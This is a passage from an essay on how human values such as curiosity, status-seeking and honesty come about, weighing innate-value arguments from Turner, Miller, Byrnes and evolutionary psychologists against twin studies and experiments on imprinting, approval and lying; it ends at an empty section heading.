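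The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses "innate" to mean only "unlearned", so an innate trait can still change. Babies dislike bitter tastes, for example, but many adults come to enjoy them. Carruthers also points out that both sides of the debate over innateness accept that people learn a great deal. They disagree about whether people learn through a few general mechanisms or through many specialised ones with some knowledge built in.

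### Whether genes can specify a value

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argued that genes can't directly make people value something if people first have to learn what it is. Genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a learned concept, such as the concept of a bird in Byrnes's mouse. Two sisters may represent their family with different neurons, for example, so their genes can't build a circuit that releases reward whenever they think about their family.

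Turner reached this argument by thinking about AI. Engineers can't tell in advance which parts of a neural network will represent trees, so they can't write a rule that detects when the network is representing a tree. He thinks the same problem rules out inborn detectors for thoughts about death, seeking power, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status.

One answer is that a concept might form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people still care about others. But some areas develop in the usual place even without sight, which weakens this reply. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues asked people blind from birth to feel 3D-printed models of faces, and found a response in the region that responds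 to faces in sighted people.

The size of the genome supports a more modest version of Turner's claim. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. That is less than one bit for every 10,000 connections, so genes can't specify most connections one by one. They could still specify a few circuits exactly, or give general rules for wiring large areas.

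Turner accepts that genes can do a lot to shape values indirectly. The nerves from the eye enter the brain in predictable places, so genes could build a detector for cute faces there and connect it to reward. Genes can also influence how fast each part of the brain learns and make children pay more attention to snake-like shapes. Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, suggests that sexual desires appear later in life mostly because the reward circuits change with age.

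A critic of Turner's essay thought he had overlooked signals from the body. Animals had circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex. When a woman sees a threatening man with a knife, these circuits prepare her body to fight or flee, and her cortex learns to predict this response and plan around it. Her genes can then influence what she does about armed men without any inborn link to the concept of an armed man. Turner agreed that some of this probably happens, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts.

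Turner first put the chance that evolution had produced a way to detect thoughts about other people below 4%. He later put the chance that genes could detect several interesting kinds of thought at about 8%, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of research on chicks. Chicks peck soon after hatching, which looks inborn, but the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had traced pecking to movements that develop inside the egg. These percentages are personal judgements, and the research on chicks is only loosely relevant to whether people have inborn values.

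### Miller's reply and the twin studies

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that Turner had misunderstood how evolution works. Genes don't have to locate anything in an adult brain, he argued. They build slightly different brains, and the versions that work better become more common. Genes also build hands, and nobody understands how they do that either. Miller thought that if Turner's argument were sound, it would also show that evolution couldn't have produced the spine or the retina.

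Another participant answered that Miller was talking about evolution and Turner about development. Selection can certainly favour people who avoid death, but that leaves open what it changes in their brains. An inborn fear of heights would prevent many deaths without requiring any concept of death. Turner gave the example of a dangerous current that frogs can learn to recognise, though it has no particular look or feel. Selection might be unable to make frogs fear the current itself, but it could make them dislike the kinds of water where such currents occur.

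Miller's main evidence was that values are heritable, meaning that genetic differences between people account for some of the differences in what they value. Researchers usually estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any extra similarity between identical twins comes from the other half of those genes, so doubling it gives the heritability:

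h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

Here each r is the correlation between twins of that kind. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, asked 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and their parents, how much they resembled people with various aims. For self-direction, or wanting to make one's own choices, the correlation was 0.38 for identical twins and 0.19 for same-sex fraternal twins, so the formula gives 2 × (0.38 − 0.19) = 0.38. The paper's fuller model, which also used the parents' answers, gave 0.39.

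| Value | Heritability | Corrected for unreliable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Benevolence | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Self-direction | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Conformity | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Stimulation | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Power | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Hedonism | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Security | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Other studies also find that values are heritable. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of values, found that the statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from about 25% to 86%. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* mentions a heritability of 56% for conservatism among twins who grew up apart, whose similarity is harder to attribute to a shared home.

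Miller also argued that if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth, their influence should fade as people learn, whereas the heritability of behaviour tends to rise with age. The evidence on political attitudes is mixed. An older study of conservatism found signs of genetic influence only after the age of 20. But Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, compared twins with average ages of 15, 21 and 27, in a sample of 1,440 families. They expected genes to matter more in the older groups but found no significant difference.

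### What heritability shows

Heritability measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, so it doesn't show how a trait develops. Genes cause nearly everyone to be born with two feet, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero because most people with fewer lost one or both in accidents. Similarly, the twin estimates can't explain why the German children and their parents all rated benevolence highly and power lowest, because twin studies analyse only differences between people.

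A trait can also be heritable without any inborn representation of it. Genes affect who plays basketball, probably because they affect height. Miller himself helped find that talking and texting on mobile phones is heritable, and nobody has an inborn concept of a phone. Turner made the same point about mathematical skill, which is heritable although our ancestors had no need for algebra. He suggested that genes affect how well the relevant parts of the brain learn. He expected similar explanations for the heritability of biases, and the same reasoning could apply to values. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* suggests that genes influence political participation partly through personality.

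Genes can also change what a child learns by changing how people treat her. A girl who is calm and affectionate from birth may get more hugs for being kind, and so come to value kindness more. Her identical twin would get similar treatment, so a twin study would count the effect as genetic. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that values passed on by teaching can look just like values passed on by genes, unless researchers have data on separated families.

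I think Turner's answer to the heritability figures succeeds. They refute the idea that all children start out the same, which Turner doesn't believe. Any account based on childhood rewards has more trouble explaining why parents seemed to matter so little. If a father's hugs teach his children to value honesty, brothers and sisters should resemble each other partly because they have the same father. Yet Kandler and colleagues estimated that, apart from genes, parents' own values accounted for about 1% of the differences between children. Other influences that the twins shared accounted for about 7%, and 65% came from experiences they didn't share and from measurement error.

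Parents may still influence values in ways these studies can't detect. If nearly all parents praise kindness, their praise could explain why most children value it without explaining why some value it more than others. Parents also treat their children differently, and two children can take different lessons from the same telling-off. The study compared children's values with their parents' values, not with what the parents rewarded. Still, it suggests that friends, teachers and chance events shape values more than the story of the father and the vase implies.

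### Curiosity that doesn't come from food

The psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys provided some of the best evidence against the old view that curiosity comes from association with food. In 1950 he and his colleagues gave four rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle held shut by a pin, a hook and a hasp. Opening it brought no food or other reward, but over 12 days the monkeys learned to open it efficiently. When the researchers later put food in the puzzle, the monkeys tended to do worse.

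Harlow's student Robert Butler shut monkeys in a box with two covered windows, only one unlocked. The monkeys learned which colour marked the unlocked window, and their only reward was a brief look at the room outside.

These monkeys had been fed by hand and had probably found food by handling things, so their curiosity might have been a secondary reinforcer. If so, it should have faded, like the girl's trust in the hugs example, because the puzzles never led to food. Instead the monkeys kept working at them day after day. An animal gets bored with a puzzle, but a rest or a new puzzle restores its interest. The psychologist Robert White used findings like these in 1959 to argue that exploring is a motive in its own right.

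Curiosity also appears very early. In 1963 Robert Fantz reported that babies less than five days old looked longer at patterns than at plain coloured discs. They had already been fed many times, but feeding would not have taught them to prefer a bull's-eye to a plain disc. Looking longer at something is only weak evidence of wanting it, but together with the evidence from monkeys, it makes an inborn interest in new or complex things very likely.

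In 1958 Harlow described baby monkeys that he had taken from their mothers and raised with two dummies, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. Even those that got all their milk from the wire dummy spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. So their attachment didn't come from food, but it could have come from a liking for softness that they seem to have had from birth. Such a liking doesn't explain curiosity about a puzzle, which isn't soft.

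An inborn love of novelty is compatible with Turner's argument. A brain can detect surprise without an inborn concept of the thing that caused it, so genes could make surprise in general rewarding. A child could then become curious about beetles or medieval history without a gene for either, and without first being praised for the interest.

### Imprinting

A newly hatched gosling or chick soon learns to follow its mother. Its genes can't specify what its particular mother looks like, and if the first large moving thing it sees is a person, it may follow the person instead. Konrad Lorenz made this behaviour, called filial imprinting, famous in the 1930s.

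In the 1980s Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn showed that chicks combine an inborn preference with learning. Chicks with almost no visual experience came to prefer a stuffed hen to a scrambled version of one. This preference depended on the head and neck, and a stuffed duck or polecat attracted them about as much as a hen. Damage to one part of the forebrain stopped chicks from learning to recognise a particular object but left the general preference intact. It seems that the crude preference keeps the chick near its mother while a separate system learns what she looks like.

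Human babies may start in a similar way. Johnson and colleagues reported in 1991 that newborns turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. This simple preference would give a baby many chances to learn about the people who look after it.

In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, the writer Jacob Cannell generalised imprinting into a theory he calls proxy matching, which he offered as an answer to Turner's problem. In this theory, a simple inborn circuit responds to something that usually accompanies the right target. While the circuit is active, the brain learns a much better concept of the target, and this concept gradually takes over from the circuit. Cannell thinks sexual attraction and empathy develop this way. The theory would explain some mistakes, such as when a chick follows a toy or a person gets angry with a chair.

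Turner doesn't see imprinting as a counterexample, because it starts from things the senses can detect. He doubts the method would work for a concept like "someone is cheating me", since he couldn't think of a simple signal that would identify cheating reliably enough. So the disagreement is about how many human concerns have such a signal, and researchers have to settle that case by case.

### Recognising brothers and sisters

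Siblings are the best-studied human case. Helping them can increase inclusive fitness, while having children with them is risky because both parents may carry the same harmful genes. Nobody can see genes, so any evolved response to siblings would have to rely on cues that usually indicated a sibling in the past.

In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides tested two such cues in about 600 people. The first was having seen one's mother care for the sibling as a newborn. Normally only an older child can see this, so for younger children the researchers proposed a second cue, the number of years the two had lived together while growing up. They asked participants how often they did favours for each sibling, whether they would donate a kidney, and how disgusting they found the idea of sex with the sibling.

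Among people who hadn't seen the sibling as a newborn with their mother, those who had lived with the sibling longer helped more and felt stronger disgust. People who had seen this helped a lot and felt strong disgust regardless of how long they had lived together. The cues also predicted how people felt about stepsiblings and adopted siblings, who they knew weren't related to them. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues found similar patterns of helping in several cultures in 2016.

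Ordinary learning could explain some of this. An older sister who sees her mother feeding the baby is also told that he is her brother and praised for helping him. But that praise probably wouldn't teach her disgust at the idea of sex with him. Lieberman and colleagues think the brain combines the cues into one estimate of relatedness, which then affects both the desire to help and the disgust. Their data are correlations between people's own reports, so they can't rule out every other explanation.

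Cannell proposed a simpler cue, familiarity, because the people we know best are usually our relatives. This fits the results for younger siblings, but years together made no difference to the older ones. If that finding is right, the evolved cue is more specific than familiarity. Seeing one's own mother with a newborn is also a hard cue for Turner to explain, because recognising it takes some learning. Perhaps an inborn response to babies' cries and faces combines with the child's existing attachment to the mother, but nobody has shown this.

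Unusual upbringings provide another test. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied marriages in Taiwan in which the bride had lived with her future husband's family since she was a small child. These couples had fewer children and divorced more often than other couples. On Israeli kibbutzim, children who grew up together in the same group hardly ever married each other, although nobody forbade it. But when Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed people from kibbutzim in 2009, many remembered being attracted to members of their group. The inborn aversion to sex with people one grew up with may therefore be weaker than the marriage records suggest.

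### Evolved ends and learned means

Evolutionary psychologists expect to find many systems like the one for siblings. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that natural selection is a source of knowledge in addition to individual experience, and that a mind with no built-in content would be at a fatal disadvantage. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) reject the view that evolution supplied only a few rewards, such as food, water and sex, and left the rest to general learning. A system good at choosing food would be bad at choosing partners, because good choices in the two cases have little in common.

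In an experiment by Joshua New and colleagues, people looked for the difference between two rapidly alternating photographs. They noticed changes to animals faster and more accurately than changes to buildings, tools or even vehicles. Their lives depend far more on noticing cars than on noticing pigeons, so their own experience should have favoured vehicles. Simple visual features didn't explain the result either, so it is good evidence that selection shaped attention. But Turner thinks genes can influence attention, and noticing animals is different from valuing them.

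The evolutionary psychologists think people inherit most of their ultimate ends and learn how to achieve them. *Human motivation is organized hierarchically, from proximal (means) to ultimate (ends)* (Dubourg, Chambon and Baumard, 2025) suggests that this can explain actions that seem unrelated to adaptive goals. For example, a man who restores old radios may want a particular valve because he wants a working radio, and want the radio because he has an inborn urge to explore and master things.

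In the learning account, the radios themselves can become an end. The two views therefore predict different behavior when a pursuit no longer serves the motive behind it. If radios are only a means to mastering things, the man should lose interest once he has nothing left to learn from them, and take up something he can still learn from. If he has come to value radios for their own sake, he should keep restoring them anyway.

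The evolutionary and learning accounts also make different predictions about childhood. If an end is inborn, children should develop it even when nobody rewards it, and it should be much the same in every culture. If it is learned, it should depend on what brought rewards where the child grew up. The sibling findings favour the evolutionary account, since people's feelings depended on specific cues from the past even when they knew a sibling was adopted. People's attachment to a football club or a make of car favours the learning account, at least as an explanation of what they become attached to.

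Such attachments don't refute the evolutionary view, because a football club may well satisfy an inborn wish to belong to a group. But a long enough list of inborn ends could explain any attachment after the fact, including a sailor's continued longing for the sea after he became a rich banker. To test the explanation, researchers would have to say beforehand which end the sea served for him, offer him another way to satisfy it, and see whether he stopped missing the sea.

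## Reputation, career and honesty as learned goals

Kokotajlo listed reputation, career achievements and honesty among people's goals. These are harder to explain than a taste for sugar, and people often lose something by being honest. But the three are connected, because a successful career and a record of honesty both improve a person's reputation.

### Being admired and being feared

In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished two ways of gaining influence over others, dominance and prestige. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* explains that dominance comes from fear, for example of violence or of losing resources. A manager whom everyone obeys because he can sack them has dominance. Prestige comes from skill or knowledge, and others grant it freely because they want to stay close to the skilled person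 and learn from them, as when young doctors still ring a retired surgeon for advice.

In *Human Status Criteria*, Buss, Durkee and colleagues (2020) asked 2,751 people in 14 countries to rate, from −4 to 4, how 240 acts, traits and events would affect someone's status and reputation among their peers.

| Act, trait or event | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Being a trusted group member | 3.05 |
| Being intelligent | 2.96 |
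| Getting into a prestigious university | 2.95 |
| Always being honest | 2.68 |
| Having an executive position | 2.62 |
| Being kind | 2.59 |
| Being unreliable | −2.42 |
| Being mean or nasty to others | −2.53 |
| Being known as a thief | −3.30 |

Honesty and an executive position were both among the 15 things that participants thought would raise status most. A child who wants approval therefore already has a reason to pursue both. The participants were mostly young, with an average age of about 23, and the study did not measure who actually had status.

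The same ratings helped to test whether harming people earns status. In *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) asked 515 Americans what each of the 240 items revealed about a person's ability and willingness to benefit others and to harm them. Traits that suggested an ability to do harm tended to raise status, but mostly because they also suggested an ability to bring benefits. For example, a strong, brave man who can hurt people can also defend his friends. After allowing for benefits, the researchers found that the ability to do harm slightly raised men's status and had no reliable effect on women's. Willingness to do harm had no reliable effect on either sex's status.

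Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022) argue in *Dominance in Humans* that dominance matters more than this. They review evidence that it increases people's influence and reproductive success independently of prestige, and that babies under a year old use size and strength to predict who will get their way. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* also concludes that prestige and dominance are distinct and both effective. The two sides may be measuring different things. A bully can get his way without anyone thinking better of him, so ratings of reputation would not capture much of his power. Kokotajlo's "reputation" seems closer to prestige.

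*Be careful what you wish for* reports five studies in which participants gave less status to people who seemed to want it badly, mainly because those people came across as selfish. Someone who cares about her work for its own sake may therefore be admired more than someone who works to be admired.

### Whether people want status itself

Eli Tyre (2024), in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, argued that natural selection did surprisingly well at making people want status. The markers of status vary widely between cultures, but people learn to recognise them, whether they are money, military success or citations in scientific journals. Some people spend decades pursuing status through careers their ancestors could not have imagined. Contraception separated sex from having children, but Tyre thought nothing similar had happened to the desire for status.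 People still know what status is and how to get it, although it no longer reliably brings descendants.

After much criticism, Tyre called the post badly written and made a narrower claim. Tyre agreed that selection hadn't made people aim at genetic fitness, but had once believed that selection couldn't do this, because it could only instil desires for things close to the senses. Male sexual desire fits that belief, because it responds to features such as smooth skin rather than to fertility itself. Tyre couldn't list similar features for status. People seek prestige even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces.

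One objection, which Tyre had raised in a footnote, is that we may call something "status" only because people turned out to want it. If our ancestors had evolved slightly different desires, we would have used the word for whatever they wanted instead. A reader pointed out that grooming marks status in some primates, but that learning this hadn't made the reader want to be groomed. The objection is a good reason not to say that selection hit a target. It weakens Tyre's narrower claim less, because what people seek on an internet forum still isn't a face or a tone of voice.

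Another reader thought Tyre had confused planning for years with having a single purpose. People also plan for years to have children, so long-term planning isn't unique to the pursuit of status. The reader would have found it more remarkable if everything a person did for status served one precise goal, but doubted that this was true of most people.

Byrnes has a similar doubt. He imagines a boy who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and dreams at dinner of becoming a film star. We would call both desires status-seeking, but the boy may never have connected them. An inborn system may make both attractive to him. Tyre replied that people pursue prestige so consistently, and in such varied forms, that they probably have a concept of it, even if they couldn't put it into words. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2023), in *Status-impact assessment*, propose a more specialised, evolved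 ability to learn and remember how different acts affect status.

In 2012, Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that people's happiness depended more on how much respect they had in their own face-to-face groups than on their income and education. This suggests that people care more about the opinions of those they know than about their rank in society, though happiness is only a rough guide to what people want.

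### Approval as an inborn reward

Byrnes thinks genes build in drives simpler than a desire for status. In *Social status part 2/2* he suggests that people have an inborn drive to feel liked or admired, which would lead them to seek prestige, and another to feel feared, which would lead them to seek dominance. He later explained the drive to feel liked or admired by what he calls Approval Reward, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) describes a brain circuit that might produce it.

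A boy shows his older sister a drawing, and she looks at him and smiles. Crude detectors in the steering part of his brain respond to her face and voice. Byrnes suggests that the boy's brain then stops attending to his own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. The smile activates his concept of happiness, which he uses for himself and other people. Because his brain is not attending to his own feelings at that moment, the steering part can treat this activity as information about how his sister feels. If he regards her as a friend, her happiness triggers a reward, and the more she matters to him, the larger the reward is.

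The same circuit would make him glad when something good happens to her that has nothing to do with him. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes distinguishes four kinds of reward that the circuit could produce:

| | The other person isn't thinking about the boy | The other person is thinking about the boy |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: he wants them to be happy | Approval Reward: he wants them to like and admire him |
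| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: he wants them to suffer | Provocation Reward: he wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes uses spiders to explain how approval could become rewarding when nobody is present. The brain can have an inborn detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for one behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider caused alarm, a child could end the alarm by closing his eyes, and would learn that hidden spiders don't matter. Instead, his brain learns to predict the alarm, and the prediction can set it off, so hearing that there is a spider behind him is enough to alarm him.

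Similarly, the boy's brain learns from many smiles to predict the reward of being liked. He can then get that reward from a letter or from realising that a puzzling remark was a compliment. Praise from a stranger online is similar enough to have the same effect. This would also help a desire for approval last, because the thought of being admired triggers some reward itself as well as predicting a later one.

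Byrnes argues that this route can't make people want genetic fitness, because it has to start with something an inborn detector can recognise, such as a face or a voice, and inclusive fitness has no such sign. If Byrnes is right, Tyre's example shows that people can want something abstract, but not that selection could have made them want just any abstract thing. The argument is weaker for grandchildren, because babies have faces and a love of babies could presumably spread to the thought of future ones.

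In *What's your take on why Approval Reward was selected for*, a reader discussing the theory with Byrnes suggested that selection might have favoured Approval Reward because reputation matters a great deal when people deal with each other repeatedly over a lifetime, but a child might not easily learn this from other rewards. This resembles Robson's argument that births are too few to learn from.

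Byrnes calls his account of particular social instincts speculative and at best oversimplified. He is confident that the brain has inborn ways of detecting other people, but nobody has found the neurons that would produce Approval Reward.

### Brain scans and social media

Brain scans support the more general claim that approval works as a reward. In 2008 Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato scanned 19 people while they gambled for money and while they read what strangers supposedly thought of them. Money and praise both increased activity in the striatum, a region that receives a lot of dopamine.

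Approval also seems to be rewarding when it comes from people out of sight. In a 2016 study, Lauren Sherman and colleagues showed teenagers their own photographs in an imitation of Instagram, with numbers of likes chosen by the researchers. Part of the striatum was more active when teenagers saw their photographs with many likes than with few. In 2021, Björn Lindström and colleagues analysed over a million social media posts and found that people posted more often when likes had been arriving at a higher rate, much as a theory of reward learning predicts.

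These studies can't show whether approval is a primary reward or a secondary reinforcer. Money also activates the striatum, and people have to learn to value it. Children hear praise along with hugs and treats from infancy, so they could learn to value praise in the same way. The scans are also too coarse to pick out the small groups of cells where Byrnes places his circuit.

In 1978 Edward Tronick and colleagues asked mothers to stop responding to their babies and keep a blank face. Babies only a few months old tried to get a response and then turned away. They evidently wanted a response long before they could know what a reputation was. But wanting a response is different from wanting approval, and even young babies have had time to learn that a responsive mother brings milk and comfort.

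### How a career becomes a goal

Nobody is born wanting to be a historian. A girl might start on that path at nine, when her teacher reads her story about a Roman soldier to the class. The approval is rewarding, and she notices most that she earned it by writing about the past. She reads more about Rome, learns more than her classmates, and earns more praise.

She also notices who other people admire. Preschool children would rather learn from knowledgeable people than from merely dominant ones, according to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*. *By Reverence, Not Fear* describes an experiment in which young children were twice as likely to copy an adult that bystanders watched as one they ignored. If the adults around the girl fall silent when a famous historian speaks, she may start to imagine being one.

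This makes her choice of career partly an accident of where she grew up. In another town, she might have wanted to be a priest or a footballer. *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans* points out that groups can keep admiring something after it has stopped being useful.

Later, approval comes from strangers, such as the anonymous experts who review her articles. When she is alone with her manuscript, she can imagine a colleague enjoying it. Byrnes suspects that people imagine how they look to others thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and get a small reward each time.

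So far, she wants people to admire her as a historian. But she may also come to treat accuracy as success, much as Molinaro and Collins's participants learned to treat certain patterns as success. Accuracy gives her faster feedback than admiration, since she can check a date this evening but may wait a year for a review. If getting dates right becomes rewarding in itself, she has a reason to finish her book even when something easier would bring her more praise.

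Admiring someone can also change what a person wants. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says Approval Reward explains why people find it normal and good for their values to change over the years. A student who admires patient scholars may be glad to become patient herself, even though she would once have found their work dull.

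Promising a reward for an activity can make children less interested in it later. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised a certificate for drawing to some preschool children who already enjoyed it. One or two weeks later, these children spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for children who had received no certificate and 18% for those who had received one as a surprise. The children who were promised a certificate may have come to see drawing as a way to get one.

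In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments and found that expected prizes tended to reduce people's interest in an activity, while praise tended to increase it, though less clearly in children. So a father who pays his daughter for each history book she reads may do less for her interest than one who enjoys talking to her about Rome.

Many adults continue their careers when they no longer need the money. In a 2004 study by Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao, about 85% of 117 lottery winners kept working. Some of the prizes were too small to retire on, and work also gives people company and respect, so this doesn't show that the winners valued the work for its own sake.

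People who turn down admiration can help us tell whether someone values the work itself or the admiration it brings. The mathematician Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, and then refused the Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize in 2010. He clearly didn't do mathematics for prizes, but he may still have cared what the few people who understood the proof thought of it.

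### Frank's argument for being honest

Approval explains a wish to seem honest more easily than a wish to be honest. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that being trustworthy is often the surest way to appear trustworthy.

Frank treats emotions as commitment devices, which hold people to a course of action even when they could gain by abandoning it. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) gives guilt and anger as examples. Guilt can stop someone from cheating even when they would expect to gain by it. Anger can make someone punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. If other people can tell that someone has these emotions, they will trust that person with opportunities they would not give to a calculating person.

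Frank uses a simple model to work out when honesty can survive. Two people start a restaurant, and each could cheat without the other finding out. If both are honest, each earns 4. If both cheat, each earns 2. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 6 and the honest partner earns nothing.

Cheats always earn more when nobody can tell who is honest, so honesty gradually dies out. If everyone can tell at no cost, honest people choose each other as partners and earn 4, while the cheats have to work together and earn 2, so cheating dies out instead.

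The more realistic case is that people can tell, but only by spending 1 on checking. An honest person who checks finds an honest partner and ends up with 3. One who doesn't check earns 4h on average, where h is the share of honest people in the population. Checking is worthwhile if

3 > 4h

which means that h is below 75%. When fewer than 75% of people are honest, honest people check their partners and earn more than the cheats, so honesty spreads. When more than 75% are honest, they stop checking, and cheats can exploit them. The population settles at about 75% honest people, so the model predicts that some people will only pretend to be honest.

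The argument requires that people can recognise honesty to some extent. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993 by letting strangers talk for half an hour before each privately chose whether to cooperate or cheat in a game for money. About 26% of players cheated overall, compared with 57% of those whose partners had expected them to cheat. The partners' predictions were well above chance, though still often wrong. People are worse at spotting individual lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

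Reputation can make up for some of this, because people don't have to judge a stranger from one conversation. Someone who cheats whenever it looks safe will eventually misjudge the risk, a mistake that someone who never considers cheating can't make. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly assumes that trustworthy people are more likely to be good trading partners and to enjoy love and friendship.

The New York Review of Books described an apparent paradox in Frank's view, since people seem to do better for themselves when they don't calculate what is best for them. Prospect explains the theory by distinguishing immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. An honest partner in a restaurant isn't aiming at future profits when she reports its takings correctly, but such profits may explain why her ancestors passed on a capacity for guilt, or why honesty worked well for her as a child.

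Young children are especially bad at seeming honest when they lie. In 2002 Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee left children alone with a hidden toy and told them not to look. Many looked and then denied it, but most of the liars aged three to five gave themselves away by naming the toy when asked to guess what it was. About half of those aged six and seven pretended not to know. So a young child who wants to seem honest does best by telling the truth, and she may have learned to value honesty by the time she can lie well.

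### How approval passes on norms

Approval and disapproval can teach children about consequences they would be slow to discover for themselves. The biologists Laureano Castro and Miguel Toro argue that human culture began to grow rapidly when parents started to approve or disapprove of what their children did, which let them pass on what they had learned. A child who eats a poisonous berry may die before she learns to avoid it, but a scolding can teach her quickly and without harm. Similarly, a child who lies may not lose a friend's trust until years later, but her mother can show disappointment at once.

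In 2014 Kang Lee, Victoria Talwar and colleagues tested whether stories could teach children honesty. They gave children aged three to seven a chance to peek at a toy, then read them a story and asked whether they had peeked. *Pinocchio* and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which liars suffer, made no clear difference to whether the children admitted it. Children were more likely to admit peeking after hearing how George Washington's father praised him for confessing that he had cut down a cherry tree. This effect disappeared when the researchers changed the ending to be about the bad consequences of lying. The experiment measured honesty only a few minutes after the story, but it suggests that the prospect of approval makes young children more honest than the threat of punishment does.

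Approval can pass on bad norms as easily as good ones. In a gang that admires people for lying to the police, a boy who wants approval will learn to do the same, and he may then despise a member who tells the truth. Teenagers often care more about what slightly older teenagers think than about what their parents think, which fits the finding of Kandler and colleagues that parents' values accounted for little of the difference between children.

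A reader objected to Byrnes that Approval Reward is better at explaining why people follow norms than why they started to enforce them. Punishing a liar earns approval only if others already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment could have started with ordinary anger at people who got in one's way. Once everyone knew that people get angry about what they think is bad, someone could get angry at liars to show her friends that she valued honesty. This is a plausible guess about history, but it would be hard to test.

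### Honesty when nobody can check

*The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society* notes that people give more generously when others are watching. They are probably more honest too, so to find out whether people value honesty itself, researchers have to give them a chance to tell a lie nobody could detect.

In an experiment that Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013, 389 students each rolled a die in private and reported the result. They received one Swiss franc for each point they reported, except that a six paid nothing. Nobody could know whether any one student had lied, but the researchers could compare all the reports with what fair dice would produce.

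If everyone had been honest, about 17% would have reported a six, which paid nothing, but only 6.4% did. Assuming that nobody falsely reported a six, about 39% of those who rolled one told the truth (6.4 divided by 16.7). The dice were fair, so about 39% of all the students were probably willing to be honest even when it cost them the most. Thirty-five percent reported a five, which paid the most, and the researchers estimated that about a fifth of students lied as much as they could.

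Some students lied by less than they could have. About 27% reported a four, far more than fair dice would produce, although a five would have paid more and nobody could have caught them. They seem to have wanted to look honest, to the experimenter or to themselves. In 2018 Uri Gneezy, Agne Kajackaite and Joel Sobel found that such partial lies were more common when the experimenter couldn't find out the true number than when he could. If the experimenter will know that you lied, a small lie doesn't make you look more honest than a big one. So a concern for reputation affects people's behaviour even when nobody can check what they did.

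Other experiments have found more honesty. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler, Anke Becker and Armin Falk telephoned people in Germany and asked them to toss a coin at home, paying 15 euros for tails and nothing for heads. Only 44% reported tails, slightly below the 50% expected if everyone told the truth.

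The amounts of money in most of these experiments were small, and people might lie more for larger sums. Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and colleagues looked at a more natural situation in 2019, when they handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks and other places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time if the wallet held no money and 51% of the time if it held about $13. In three countries, the researchers also tried about $94:

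| Money in the wallet | Share of owners contacted |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| About $13 | 61% |
| About $94 | 72% |

People who cared only about money should have kept the fuller wallets more often. The researchers suggest that keeping more money would have made the staff feel more like thieves. Staff also contacted the owner more often when the wallet contained a key, which was valuable only to the owner, so some of them probably cared about the owner too. Staff who kept a wallet could have been caught, since someone had handed it to them, but the researchers found no sign that fear of punishment explained the results.

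These experiments are good evidence that many people value honesty beyond any benefit they get from others for it, but they don't show how people came to value it. In 2016 Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz reported that, in a similar die-rolling experiment in 23 countries, students were more honest in countries with less corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. We would expect this if people learn honesty from those around them, though honest people may also make their countries less corrupt.

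### Giving up reputation for a principle or a stranger

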